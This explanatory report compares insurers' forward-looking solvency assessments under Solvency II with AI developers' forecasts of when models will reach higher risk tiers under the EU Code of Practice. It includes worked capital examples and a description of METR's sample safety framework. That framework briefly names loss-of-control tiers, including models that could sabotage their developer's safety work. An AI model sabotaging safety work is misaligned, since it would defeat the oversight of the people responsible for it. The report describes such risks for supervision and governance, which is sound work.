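# Insurers' solvency projections and AI developers' risk-tier forecasts: how reliable they are and how supervisors can check them

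## What are an ORSA and a frontier AI risk report, and what does each say about the future?

An own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA) is an insurer's assessment of whether it has enough capital for the risks it runs, now and over the period of its business plan. Insurers in the European Union must do one at least once a year under Solvency II, the EU's prudential law for insurers, which has applied since 2016. Since 2025, developers of the most advanced AI models have had a similar but narrower task if they follow the safety part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They commit to estimating when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. A risk tier is a measurable level of model capability at which a given danger calls for stronger safeguards.

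Insurers send their ORSAs to their national insurance authority, and AI developers send their risk reports to the AI Office, the department of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. In both cases, the supervisor receives a statement about the future from a company that knows its own business far better than the supervisor does.

### Capital, the solvency ratio and the ORSA

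An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, sometimes decades later for pensions and life insurance. It sets aside money for the claims it expects and invests that money in the meantime. It also needs a cushion in case claims are higher than expected or its investments lose value. Solvency II calls this cushion own funds, which is roughly the value of everything the insurer owns minus everything it owes.

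The law also sets how large the cushion must be. The required amount, called the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), is set so that the chance of one year's losses exceeding it should be 0.5%, or 1 in 200. The solvency ratio, the number that insurers and their supervisors quote most often, is own funds divided by the SCR, expressed as a percentage.

A hypothetical insurer has assets worth €1,169 million and obligations worth €1,000 million, so its own funds are €169 million. If its SCR is €100 million, its solvency ratio is 169%. If €200 million of the assets are shares and share prices fall by 30%, the insurer loses €60 million. Its own funds drop to €109 million and its solvency ratio to 109%, not far above the legal minimum of 100%. In a real calculation, the SCR would also shrink a little, because the insurer would have less money left in shares to lose. Some life insurers can also pass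 part of an investment loss on to their policyholders.

The SCR looks one year ahead, and most insurers calculate it with a standard formula that cannot fit every business. The ORSA is meant to fill both gaps. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates the national supervisors, leaves the method largely to the insurer. Under EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment*, the insurer should form its own view of its overall solvency needs, meaning the capital and other means it needs for all its material risks, including those that the SCR leaves out and those that cannot be quantified. The insurer also projects its own funds over the business planning period, usually three to five years, and where appropriate tests its position against bad scenarios such as the share price fall above. It keeps a record of each assessment and sends the supervisor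 a report.

### General-purpose AI, systemic risk and the Code of Practice

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different kinds of work. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread widely through the products and services built on the model.

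Nobody can measure a model's systemic risk directly, so the EU uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). It listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as above the threshold, though newer models have since overtaken all four. Companies with such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

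The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, and the Code of Practice is meant to supply it. Independent experts wrote the Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but complying with the Act is mandatory. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. CSET therefore slightly overstates the benefit of signing when it describes a presumption that the company complies with the law. For companies that follow the Code, the European Commission (2025) has said that it will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to it. Its enforcement powers, which include requests for information and access to models, began on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu,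 *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories. The best known are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral AI. The other 14 are Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Domyn, Fastweb, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI, which develops the Grok models, has also signed, but only the Safety and Security chapter. The list does not include Meta, which announced in 2025 that it would not sign, or DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers.

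The list doesn't reliably show which companies must give the AI Office an estimate. Companies can opt out of a chapter, and a company that neither has nor plans to build a systemic-risk model can still sign the Safety and Security chapter and choose which of its models to apply it to. The Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers. These clearly include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, which built the four models that CSET named.

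### Framework, Model Report and company risk report

Three documents with similar names circulate in this field, and the Code puts the estimates in only one of them.

The Safety and Security Framework ("Framework") describes how a signatory manages systemic risk across the company. In it, the company defines its risk tiers, explains what safeguards it would need at each tier, names who is responsible for what, and gives a tier estimate for each systemic risk for which it has defined tiers. The Code treats four systemic risks as compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

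OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the company's Framework, gives an example of risk tiers. At Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons, a model can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known threat. At Tier 3, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, given the right equipment, can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. If a company's most capable model were at Tier 2, its tier estimate would be its forecast of when it will have a Tier 3 model. OpenAI sets out no comparable tiers for harmful manipulation in the summary and describes its approach to that risk as exploratory.

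The Model Report covers a particular model, and a signatory prepares it for the AI Office before placing that model on the market. It contains the test results, the safeguards and the company's reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. The Code does not require it to contain a tier estimate. The nearest thing to one is a high-level outline of how the company means to develop the model over the next six months and how later models may differ from it. A supervisor still needs the Model Report to check a tier estimate, because its test results are evidence of which tier the new model has reached.

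Company risk reports have a different origin. Some developers had their own safety policies before the Code existed and still publish documents under them. The clearest case is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In version 3.0, from February 2026, the company committed to publishing regular Risk Reports on the current dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and handles legal requirements in separate documents. It published the second report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, with a less reassuring verdict than in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These reports mainly assess present risk. The forward-looking part required by version 3.0 is an outline of how the company will keep monitoring and reducing risk, with no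 date for the next threshold.

OpenAI's document names are easy to confuse in the same way. Its Preparedness Framework is the company's own policy, while its Frontier Governance Framework is meant to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI law and of EU law.

| | Framework | Model Report | Anthropic's Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Code of Practice | Code of Practice | The company's own policy |
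| Scope | All the developer's models with systemic risk | One model, or several closely linked ones | All public models, plus internal ones that pose significant extra risk |
| Who sees the full text | AI Office, within five business days of sign-off | AI Office, by market launch; up to 15 business days later if an interim report comes first | Staff, and outside reviewers in some cases |
| Rhythm | Review at least every 12 months | Update at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | New report every three to six months |
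| Content about the future | Tier estimates | Development plans for six months | Plans for monitoring and reducing risk |

Outsiders see much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticised this in 2025 as a serious limit on public scrutiny. A developer can therefore give the AI Office an estimate of when its models will reach a risk tier that no outside researcher ever sees.

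### Conditional projections and forecasts

An insurer might write in its ORSA that its solvency ratio will fall to 109% if share prices fall by 30%. This is a conditional projection, a statement of what would follow if stated assumptions held. The insurer is not predicting that shares will fall or estimating how likely a fall is. If shares rise by 10% the next year, the projection has not failed, because its condition was not met. It would be wrong if shares fell by 30%, the other assumptions held, and the ratio fell to 95% instead.

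A forecast states, without conditions, what will happen by a given date or how likely it is. An example is "There is a 50% chance that we will have a model above our current tier within 12 months." After 12 months, the supervisor can check whether the developer has such a model and compare the outcome with the stated probability.

An ORSA consists mostly of conditional projections. The stress tests are clearly conditional, and even the central projection of own funds depends on a business plan's assumptions about sales, interest rates and dividends. But an insurer normally believes its own plan, so a reader can fairly treat the central projection as close to a forecast. The ORSA also contains a probability, the 1-in-200 standard used to set the SCR, which is the denominator of every solvency ratio.

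A tier estimate is a forecast of when the developer will have a more dangerous model. Under the Code, the developer gives the time at which it reasonably foresees this happening, as a range of dates or a probability distribution. It must state its assumptions, and it also vouches for them. A developer that wrote only "if we train with ten times the computing power, we will pass the tier within a year" would be giving a conditional projection, without saying when it expects to pass the tier. A bare range such as "6 to 18 months" does give a time, but the supervisor cannot tell whether the company is 60% or 95% sure of it. Samwald and colleagues also specify in the Code that the AI Office will understand information about future developments as subject to change.

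The usual standard for probability forecasts is calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen.

Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. If a developer gave a 50% chance of passing a tier within a year and then passed it, that one outcome doesn't show whether 50% was the right estimate. Conditional projections without probabilities have no calibration to measure, so a supervisor has to check instead whether the insurer correctly worked out the effect of the conditions that actually arose. The SCR does include a probability, but a single company's record can't test it, because an insurer that held exactly the required capital every year would fail on average once in 200 years.

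## How does an insurer project its capital over the business plan?

An insurer starts from its existing business plan. It projects its balance sheet, own funds and SCR for the end of each year in the plan, then repeats the calculation under worse assumptions. The law sets out in detail how to calculate today's SCR but contains few rules for projecting future ones, so two insurers with identical business can arrive at different solvency ratios for year three without either making a mistake.

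### What the rules require

Article 45 of the Solvency II directive requires every ORSA to assess three things. The first is the insurer's overall solvency needs, given its risks, its strategy and the risk limits it has set. The second is whether the insurer will comply at all times with the capital requirements and with the rules on technical provisions, the amounts it sets aside for future claims. The third is how far its risks differ from the assumptions behind the SCR.

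Under the same article, the ORSA does not serve to calculate a capital requirement. If an insurer with an SCR of €400 million concludes that it needs €440 million, its legal requirement stays at €400 million. The supervisor can impose a capital add-on, but only through a separate procedure with its own conditions. Because the ORSA does not automatically raise the requirement, an insurer has less reason to play down its needs. It still has some reason to do so, since a supervisor who reads about a large gap may well start to consider an add-on.

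Article 262 of the 2015 Delegated Regulation, the Commission's detailed rules under the directive, requires an insurer's assessment of its overall solvency needs to be forward-looking. The assessment must cover the risks the insurer faces or could face, including those that would arise from a change in its strategy or the economy, and the kind and quality of own funds suited to those risks. It must also take account of the periods over which long-term risks develop, though the article does not specify a number of years.

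More detail comes from the guidelines, which EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015) sets out with an explanatory text. Three of them govern the projection:

- Guideline 7 calls for a figure for the insurer's capital needs and a description of the other means it would use, covering all material risks. Where appropriate, the insurer should put those risks through a sufficiently wide range of stress tests or scenarios.
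- Guideline 8 calls for a medium-term or long-term view, as appropriate.
- Guideline 10 deals with compliance with the legal requirements. The insurer should analyse possible material changes in its risks, the amount and quality of its own funds over the whole business planning period, and how the mix of own funds will change as capital instruments mature or the insurer repays them.

According to the explanatory text, an insurer needs to project its capital needs at least over its business planning period. It can choose its own methods, assumptions, parameters and confidence levels, as long as they are reasonable. National supervisors must make every effort to comply with the guidelines, and any that do not comply must tell EIOPA why.

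When EIOPA consulted on the draft in 2014, insurers objected that EU law did not prescribe the stress tests and the documentation. EIOPA replied that an insurer cannot plan for the future without analysing possible scenarios, and cannot be properly prepared if none of those scenarios is highly unfavourable. It accepted that small insurers with simple risks should not have to make the assessment of overall solvency needs more complex than the SCR calculation. Some insurers therefore use simple stress tests, while others run elaborate models.

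### From the business plan to the balance sheet

An insurer's business plan contains its targets and expectations for sales, prices, claims, expenses, investments and dividends. To project its capital from this plan, the insurer also has to make assumptions about external conditions, above all interest rates, share prices and inflation.

The insurer then projects its balance sheet one year at a time. Premiums and investment income add to the assets, while claims, expenses, tax and dividends reduce them. The insurer also estimates its technical provisions at the end of each year, based on the policies it expects to have by then and its assumed interest rates. Own funds are roughly the assets minus the technical provisions.

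A hypothetical insurer has own funds of €600 million and an SCR of €400 million, so its solvency ratio is 150%. It expects to generate €50 million of new own funds each year after tax and plans to pay a yearly dividend of €30 million. Its projected own funds therefore grow by €20 million a year, to €620 million after the first year.

An insurer needs to project the composition of its own funds as well as the total. Suppose that 100 of the 600 is a subordinated bond, a debt that counts as own funds because its holders are paid only after the policyholders. If the bond matures in year 2 and the insurer doesn't replace it, own funds that year will be 540 instead of 640. Guideline 10 covers such events, which are easy to overlook in a projection that only adds profits and subtracts dividends. The rest of the example assumes that the insurer replaces the bond on time.

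### Projecting the SCR

The SCR is harder to project than own funds. Under the standard formula, the insurer calculates how much it would lose in each of a series of prescribed shocks, such as a fall in share prices or a jump in claims, and combines the results, assuming the shocks do not all happen at once. To do this properly for year three, it would need a complete list of the assets and policies it will hold then, which doesn't exist yet.

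Many insurers therefore use a shortcut. They split today's SCR into its main parts and assume that each part grows in line with something the business plan does project. The example insurer's SCR of 400 might be made up of 250 for market risk, 200 for underwriting risk (the risk that claims or costs turn out higher than expected) and 43 for operational risk, such as fraud or system failures. These add up to 493, but the standard formula assumes a correlation of only 0.25 between market and underwriting risk, so those two parts combine to √(250² + 200² + 2 × 0.25 × 250 × 200) = 357. Adding the 43 for operational risk gives 400.

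For year 1, the plan shows investments growing by 3% and insurance business by 8%. Market risk rises to 257.5 and underwriting risk to 216, which combine to 375. Adding operational risk of 45 brings the SCR to 420, an increase of 5%. The insurer assumes the same growth in the following two years.

| | Own funds | SCR | Solvency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 600 | 400 | 150% |
| Year 1 | 620 | 420 | 147.6% |
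| Year 2 | 640 | 441 | 145.1% |
| Year 3 | 660 | 463 | 142.5% |

The ratio falls every year, although the insurer is profitable and its own funds are growing, because its SCR grows faster. In the first year, own funds grow by 3.3% and the SCR by 5%. To keep the ratio at 150%, the insurer would have to cut that year's dividend from 30 to 20 so that own funds grew by 30.

The shortcut works well as long as the business keeps roughly its present shape, but badly if the insurer plans to start a new line of business or move from bonds into property, because the link between the size of the business and its risk will then change. EIOPA expects the projection to take account of likely changes in risk and strategy, and of how sensitive the results are to the assumptions. If the example insurer's SCR grows by 7% a year instead of 5%, its ratio in year 3 will be 134.7% instead of 142.5%.

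These figures form the base case, which describes what happens if the plan works out.

### Stress tests

In a stress test, the insurer assumes that something bad happens during the plan and recalculates the projection. The example insurer assumes that during year 1 share prices fall by 25% and interest rates on corporate bonds rise by half a percentage point relative to safe bonds. It expects to hold 400 in shares, so it loses 100 on them. It also expects to hold 1,250 in corporate bonds, whose value falls by about 8% for each percentage point of that rise, so it loses 50 on them. These losses reduce own funds at the end of year 1 from 620 to 470.

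The SCR changes as well. The smaller shareholding lowers it, but the standard formula also reduces the SCR for the tax an insurer would save after a large loss and, in life insurance, for the discretionary bonuses it could withhold from policyholders. An insurer that has just made a large loss has less future profit against which to offset a further loss and fewer bonuses to cut, so it gets a smaller reduction. In the example, this outweighs the effect of the smaller shareholding, and the SCR rises to 430 instead of 420. The solvency ratio is 470 divided by 430, or 109%.

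If the stress test had kept the SCR at its planned 420, the ratio would have been 112%. The difference is small here but grows with the size of the loss, so a supervisor reading an ORSA can usefully check whether the insurer recalculated both its own funds and its SCR.

An insurer can stress one assumption at a time (often called a sensitivity analysis) or build a scenario in which several things go wrong together. Scenarios are more realistic, because a recession tends to bring falling share prices, defaults and policy cancellations. EIOPA says insurers should consider outside factors such as changes in the economy, the law, taxation and the insurance market, but it does not prescribe particular shocks or their severity. The 109% therefore depends on the insurer's choice of a 25% fall in share prices, and another insurer could have chosen 15% and reported a much higher figure.

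### Reverse stress tests

A reverse stress test partly guards against this weakness, because the insurer starts from the bad outcome and works back to its causes. The example insurer might ask what would bring its solvency ratio down to the legal minimum of 100% in year 1. If the SCR were again 430, own funds would have to fall by 190, from 620 to 430. With the same loss of 50 on bonds, the insurer would have to lose the other 140 on its shares, a fall of 35%.

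The insurer then has to judge how plausible that is. European share prices fell by more than a third within a few weeks in early 2020, so the possibility is not remote. The insurer can also look for quite different events that could cause the same loss, such as a court ruling that forces it to pay a type of claim it thought it had excluded, or the failure of a reinsurer, a company that has agreed to bear part of its claims.

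The method doesn't produce a probability either, but it prevents the insurer from making the result look better by picking a mild scenario, because the outcome is fixed in advance. The insurer can still misjudge which causes are likely.

According to EIOPA's explanatory text, insurers will need to run stress tests, reverse stress tests and scenario analyses regularly, on a scale proportionate to their business. Neither Article 45 nor Article 262 mentions reverse stress tests, so the expectation that insurers will run them is based on the guidelines.

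### Management actions

An insurer that has lost a quarter of its own funds would respond, and the ORSA may include such responses, known as management actions. The example insurer cancels the year's dividend of 30 and issues 70 of new subordinated debt.

| Year 1 | Own funds | SCR | Solvency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 620 | 420 | 147.6% |
| After the stress | 470 | 430 | 109.3% |
| Dividend cancelled | 500 | 430 | 116.3% |
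| Dividend cancelled and debt issued | 570 | 430 | 132.6% |

The stress lowers the ratio by 38 points, and the assumed management actions then raise it from 109% to 133%. A reader who sees only the 133% learns little about how exposed the insurer is. Both ratios depend on markets and the balance sheet, but the 133% also depends on whether managers will act and whether they can.

EIOPA therefore expects insurers to assess the financial effect of each action, any preconditions that could stop it from working, and how they would carry it out under financial stress. It also wants the actions to be ones the insurer could realistically take.

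Both actions in the example could fail. If the insurer paid its dividend in May and shares fall in October, it has no dividend to cancel until the following year. A parent company that relies on the dividend may also press a subsidiary to pay it.

The new debt is the more doubtful of the two, because the insurer would be trying to borrow just after a market fall, when investors demand higher interest and other insurers with the same problem may be trying to borrow too. Under EIOPA's explanatory text, an insurer has to consider its access to capital markets, the state of those markets, its dependence on particular investors, and the effect of other insurers raising capital at the same time. Even if the issue succeeds, debt of 70 at an interest rate of 9% would cost 6.3 a year before tax, nearly a third of the 20 by which own funds were due to grow each year.

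### Comparing the result with the insurer's own limits

Insurers usually aim to hold more capital than the legal minimum of 100%. An insurer that falls below the minimum must restore its capital under its supervisor's oversight, and it may lose customers well before its capital falls that far. So insurers set their own limits, usually called the risk appetite or, in the directive's wording, risk tolerance limits.

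Suppose the example insurer's board wants a ratio of at least 140% in the base case and at least 125% after a severe stress and the insurer's response to it. The base case passes in all three years, though the margin falls to 2.5 points by year 3. The stressed case passes if the insurer cancels the dividend and borrows, but fails if it only cancels the dividend. The plan therefore depends on the insurer being able to borrow in bad times. The board could accept that, or lower the planned dividend now, buy more reinsurance, sell some of the shares or grow more slowly.

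The effects of the stress continue after year 1. If own funds grow again by 20 a year and the SCR by 5%, the ratio falls from 133% to 131% in year 2 and 129% in year 3. Interest on the new debt would lower it slightly more.

The solvency ratio is based on the legal formula, but the insurer must also make its own estimate of its overall solvency needs. For example, the standard formula requires no capital against the risk that bonds issued by an EU government in its own currency lose value relative to safer ones. If the example insurer holds many such bonds and thinks it needs 40 for this risk, its overall solvency needs today would be 440. Its own funds of 600 would cover them 1.36 times instead of 1.5 times.

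EIOPA warns that an insurer's own estimate of the capital it needs is not readily comparable with the SCR. The insurer may aim for more certainty than the 1-in-200 standard to get a better credit rating, look further ahead than one year, or count management actions. If its estimate is 440 and the SCR is 400, the formula could be missing a risk, or the insurer could be more cautious. A reader has to check the insurer's assumptions to tell which. When the insurer assesses its compliance with the legal requirements in the ORSA, it must value its assets and obligations by Solvency II's rules. It may use other rules for its own view, but it has to explain why they suit its business better and estimate how much difference they make.

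The insurer must keep a record detailed enough for a qualified outsider to evaluate the projection. EIOPA expects the record to include the assumptions and the reasons for them, a description of the stress tests, how the insurer dealt with uncertain data, and the planned management actions and their effect on the result. Without that record, a supervisor could hardly compare the plan with the outcome a few years later.

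If an insurer's risks change significantly during the year, it must do a new ORSA without delay. This can happen when it starts a new line of business, takes over a large portfolio of policies or changes its reinsurance substantially. The insurer is also supposed to use the ORSA to consider major decisions before taking them, though updating the last assessment may be enough.

### How many years insurers look ahead

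EU rules tie the minimum horizon to the insurer's own business plan and don't set a number of years. The UK's insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, works with three to five years. A review of ORSAs in the Isle of Man, which has its own insurance rules separate from the UK's and the EU's, found that 53% of insurers had used a one-year horizon. Many insurers on the island are captives, which cover only the risks of the company that owns them and often have simple business, so the figure is probably a poor guide to large European insurers.

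An EU insurer would find it hard to justify projecting only one year ahead. EIOPA describes analysis beyond one year as an important part of the ORSA, and it expects the record to show overall solvency needs over both one year and a longer period. A one-year projection also adds little to the SCR, which already covers one year.

In the example, a one-year projection would show the ratio falling from 150% to 147.6%, which would cause little concern. Over five years, with the same assumptions, it falls to 137.1%, below the board's limit of 140%. The business needs capital faster than it produces it from the first year, but the ratio takes several years to fall below the limit.

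Projections become less reliable as the horizon lengthens. The insurer largely knows the contracts and prices behind next year's sales targets, but its targets for year five are more speculative. Even five years is short for a life insurer with 30-year guarantees, so it may make sense to add a rougher long-term projection to the detailed one.

ORSAs also differ in how finely they break down their results. US guidance from 2026 covers how insurers should show their capital needs by risk category. The example insurer would report 250 for market risk, 200 for underwriting risk and 43 for operational risk, as well as the total of 400. If the year 1 SCR then turned out to be 440 instead of the projected 420, a supervisor could see which category was responsible. If insurers reported only the total, one that underestimated one risk and overestimated another by the same amount would look accurate.

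### What changes on 30 January 2027

A November 2024 directive amends Solvency II with effect from 30 January 2027. Its main additions for capital projections are analyses of climate change and of the wider economy and financial system.

In its July 2021 sustainable finance strategy, the Commission undertook to propose that insurers analyse climate change scenarios, according to the recitals of the amending directive. The new Article 45a requires an insurer to assess in its ORSA whether climate change exposes it to material risk. If it does, the insurer must analyse how at least two long-term scenarios would affect its business, one in which global warming stays below two degrees Celsius and one in which it goes significantly beyond. It must repeat the analysis at least every three years. Small insurers with simple business do not have to run the scenarios.

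These scenarios run for decades, much longer than any business plan, so the insurer cannot just add them to a three-year projection as another stress test. Its policies and investments will be largely different by 2050, and it has to make assumptions about them. The result is better read as a test of the business model than as a solvency ratio for a future date. *EIOPA Monitoring Exercise Marks Progress in the Integration of Climate Change Considerations*, a summary by the consultancy iason, reports from EIOPA's 2024 monitoring that insurers had increasingly made climate analysis part of their risk management and capital planning. The European Actuary's *Solvency II 2020 Review* (2025) noted that the rules on managing the risks insurers find were not yet concrete.

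The second addition is macroprudential, meaning that it concerns the stability of the whole financial system. Insurers will have to consider how developments in the economy and financial markets could affect them, and some will have to consider how their own behaviour could affect the markets. If the example insurer's management action is to sell shares after a fall to reduce its SCR, the sale will have no noticeable effect on others, but if fifty large insurers have the same plan, they will push prices down further and each will recover less than its ORSA assumed. Supervisors will require the full analysis only from some insurers. Between October 2024 and January 2025, EIOPA consulted on a draft technical standard with criteria for choosing them, according to *EIOPA consultations and the Solvency II review* (2024), a paper by the actuarial consultancy Milliman.

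The amended directive will also let small and non-complex insurers do an ORSA only every two years, unless their supervisor wants it more often.

While the directive adds to the ORSA, EIOPA is cutting its guidelines. In April 2026, it proposed shortening 13 sets of Solvency II guidelines, including the ORSA set, without adding any requirements (EIOPA, 2026). The 13 sets contain 294 guidelines, and the Actuarial Association of Europe counted about 83 proposed deletions, or 28%. According to the association, EIOPA proposed deleting guidelines that the revised law already covers or that supervisors and insurers now follow as a matter of course. The association's summary, *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), places some of the deletions in the ORSA set but does not list them by number.

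Guideline 14 calls for an ORSA at least once a year. The first reason would fit it, because the amended directive now regulates that frequency, but this is only a guess at what EIOPA chose.

Deleting Guidelines 8 and 10 would change less than it seems to for most of the projection, because Article 262 would still require insurers to look forward and Article 45 would still require them to comply continuously. Insurance Europe, the industry body, makes the same point about the whole effort to shorten the guidelines in *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), saying that deleting a guideline does not reduce an insurer's work where the underlying requirement stays in force. It also asked EIOPA to keep the ORSA forward-looking, proportionate and clearly linked to strategic decisions.

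Reverse stress tests and the expectation of a projection over the whole planning period are more at risk of being lost, because they are spelled out only in the guidelines and their explanatory text. The Actuarial Association of Europe's consultation response, *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), has no specific comment on the ORSA guidelines, but its general objection also applies here. A practice may be well established because a guideline requires it, and it may fade once the guideline has gone and the supervisors who remember it have moved on.

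The consultation closed on 8 July 2026. A week later, EIOPA published a separate package of eight sets of guidelines and draft technical standards, which completed its tasks under the Solvency II review, as XBRL International's *EIOPA completes Solvency II Review mandate* (2026) reported. At the end of September, the Spanish trade publication Inese's *Eiopa avanza en la reducción de cargas administrativas para el seguro* reported that EIOPA had revised 25 sets of guidelines and shortened them by about a third. EIOPA had finished only nine sets before the April proposal, so the 25 probably include the 13. But the article doesn't mention the ORSA set or distinguish final texts from proposals, so it is uncertain whether EIOPA has adopted the shorter ORSA guidelines. The revised guidelines are due to take effect on 30 January 2027 together with the directive. Until then, insurers still prepare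 their projections under the 2015 guidelines.

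## How does an AI developer estimate when a model will reach the next risk tier?

An insurer projects its capital from today's SCR, which it calculates by a method set in law, but an AI developer has no official formula for measuring how dangerous its models are. It defines its own risk tiers, tests which ones its models have reached, and chooses its own method for estimating when they will reach the next. Most methods extend a past trend in test results and adjust it for the company's plans.

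### What the Code requires

For each systemic risk with defined tiers, Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires a signatory to estimate when a model will reach the next tier. The Code requires tiers for the four risks it names, so a signatory must give at least four estimates. For any other systemic risk it identifies, a signatory can use different criteria if tiers don't suit the risk, and then it doesn't have to give an estimate.

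Under the measure, the company estimates when it reasonably foresees having a model above its current highest tier. Because the measure refers to having a model rather than selling one, models used only internally appear to count. If the company's public models are at Tier 2 and an unreleased one is at Tier 3, it has to estimate when it will have a model above Tier 3. There should always be a next tier to forecast, because the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached.

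To produce its time range or probability distribution, the company may take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys and other estimates that it has produced with other providers. It must justify the result, and the justification must cover both assumptions and uncertainties. A Framework that gave "12 to 24 months" for cyberattacks without explanation would not meet this requirement.

The Code does not specify a probability for "reasonably foresee". A company that sees a 10% chance of reaching the next tier within 10 months and a 50% chance within 13 months could defend either 10 or 13 months as its estimate. An early date may therefore mean that the company expects fast progress, or only that it is being cautious.

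The estimate matters mostly because safeguards take time to build. A signatory that can foresee its risks soon becoming unacceptable has to act before proceeding. If the safeguards for the next tier take 18 months to build and the company expects to reach that tier in 13, it has to start earlier, build faster or hold the model back.

### Other duties to look ahead

The AI Act contains a simpler forecast. Article 52(1), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires a provider to notify the Commission when a model meets the legal condition for systemic risk, normally by passing the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The notice is due without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will.

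Before training starts, a company can often predict when a model will reach the next risk tier. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission argues that large training runs take considerable planning, including allocating computing power in advance. A company that knows how many chips it will use, and for how long, can work out the total number of operations. But the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call this total an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities. A leading developer will also have to notify the Commission of most of its major new models, whichever risk tier they reach.

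The notification sets a deadline for the tier estimates, because the signatory must finalise its Framework within four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market.

After that, three more duties in the Code concern the future:

- **The next 12 months.** In its regular review of the Framework, the company takes into account how it expects to develop, sell and use its models over the next 12 months (Measure 1.3).
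- **Conditions for failure.** In the Model Report, the company lists the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the model's risks would no longer hold (Measure 7.2).
- **The next six months.** The development outline in the Model Report covers the techniques and assets the company will use, including other AI models, and the new safeguards it plans (Measure 7.3).

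The list of conditions is a set of conditional projections. For example, a company might write that its reasoning holds only as long as the model can't use a certain kind of hacking tool. If the model gains that ability, or another listed condition arises, the company has to update the Model Report. None of these duties produces a date for the next tier, but they require much of the same forecasting. A tier estimate of eight months would seem inconsistent with a six-month outlook that foresaw hardly any change.

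Under recital (d) of the chapter, this information is subject to change, so a company that estimated 13 months in January and 8 months in June has not broken a commitment. It must still keep the Framework up to date and record in a changelog how and why it changed the document, so the old estimate and the reasons for replacing it should both remain on file.

### METR's model Framework

METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has written a sample Framework that developers can copy and adapt. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written as if by an imaginary developer and includes a form for the tier estimate. METR does not present it as a recommendation and says it may not fully comply with the Code.

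On METR's form for cyberattacks, the developer states the probability, in per cent, that it will have a model above its current highest tier within a certain number of months. It then gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the date, along with its justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. A 10th percentile of ten months means the developer sees a 10% chance of passing its current highest tier within ten months. METR leaves every figure blank and tells developers to repeat the form for each risk.

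A developer that completed the form would give the AI Office more than the Code requires, because the three percentiles show how unsure the developer is about when its model will reach the next risk tier.

The specimen also gives an example of measurable tiers. METR sets the first cyber tier at the point where a model succeeds half the time at hacking exercises that take a typical human expert eight hours. The second starts at 40 hours. For the second tier, the imaginary developer promises to have security strong enough to stop sophisticated state-backed thieves from stealing the model in place before development begins. METR adds that security of this standard, which the research organisation RAND has outlined, does not exist yet. A developer at the eight-hour tier would therefore need a good estimate of when its models will reach the 40-hour tier.

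Under loss of control, METR has one tier for models that can do AI research and another for models that could sabotage their developer's safety work, and neither ranks above the other. A developer with a model in only one of these tiers would have to decide what "the highest tier" means. The safest reading is that each tier needs its own estimate.

The current specimen says little about method. An older version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, written for the third draft of the Code, had a section on forecasting with a list of techniques:

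- experiments on how capabilities grow with model size and computing power
- comparisons between successive generations of models
- extrapolation of trends, both the company's own and those across the field
- structured interviews with experts
- comparisons with outsiders' tests

It listed all of them under future work and gave no results. Later versions dropped the list and refer developers to research papers, including METR's own study of the length of tasks AI can complete.

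### Extending a trend

The simplest method is to plot past test results and extend the trend. This works poorly with ordinary benchmarks because their scores can't exceed 100%. If a score rises from 60% to 90% in one year, it can't rise another 30 points the next, and a perfect score doesn't show how far a model's abilities extend beyond the test.

Task length has no such ceiling. The tester measures how long human experts take on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the model's 50% time horizon. According to Wikiwand, which republishes Wikipedia articles, METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was 14.5 hours. Developers have released stronger models since.

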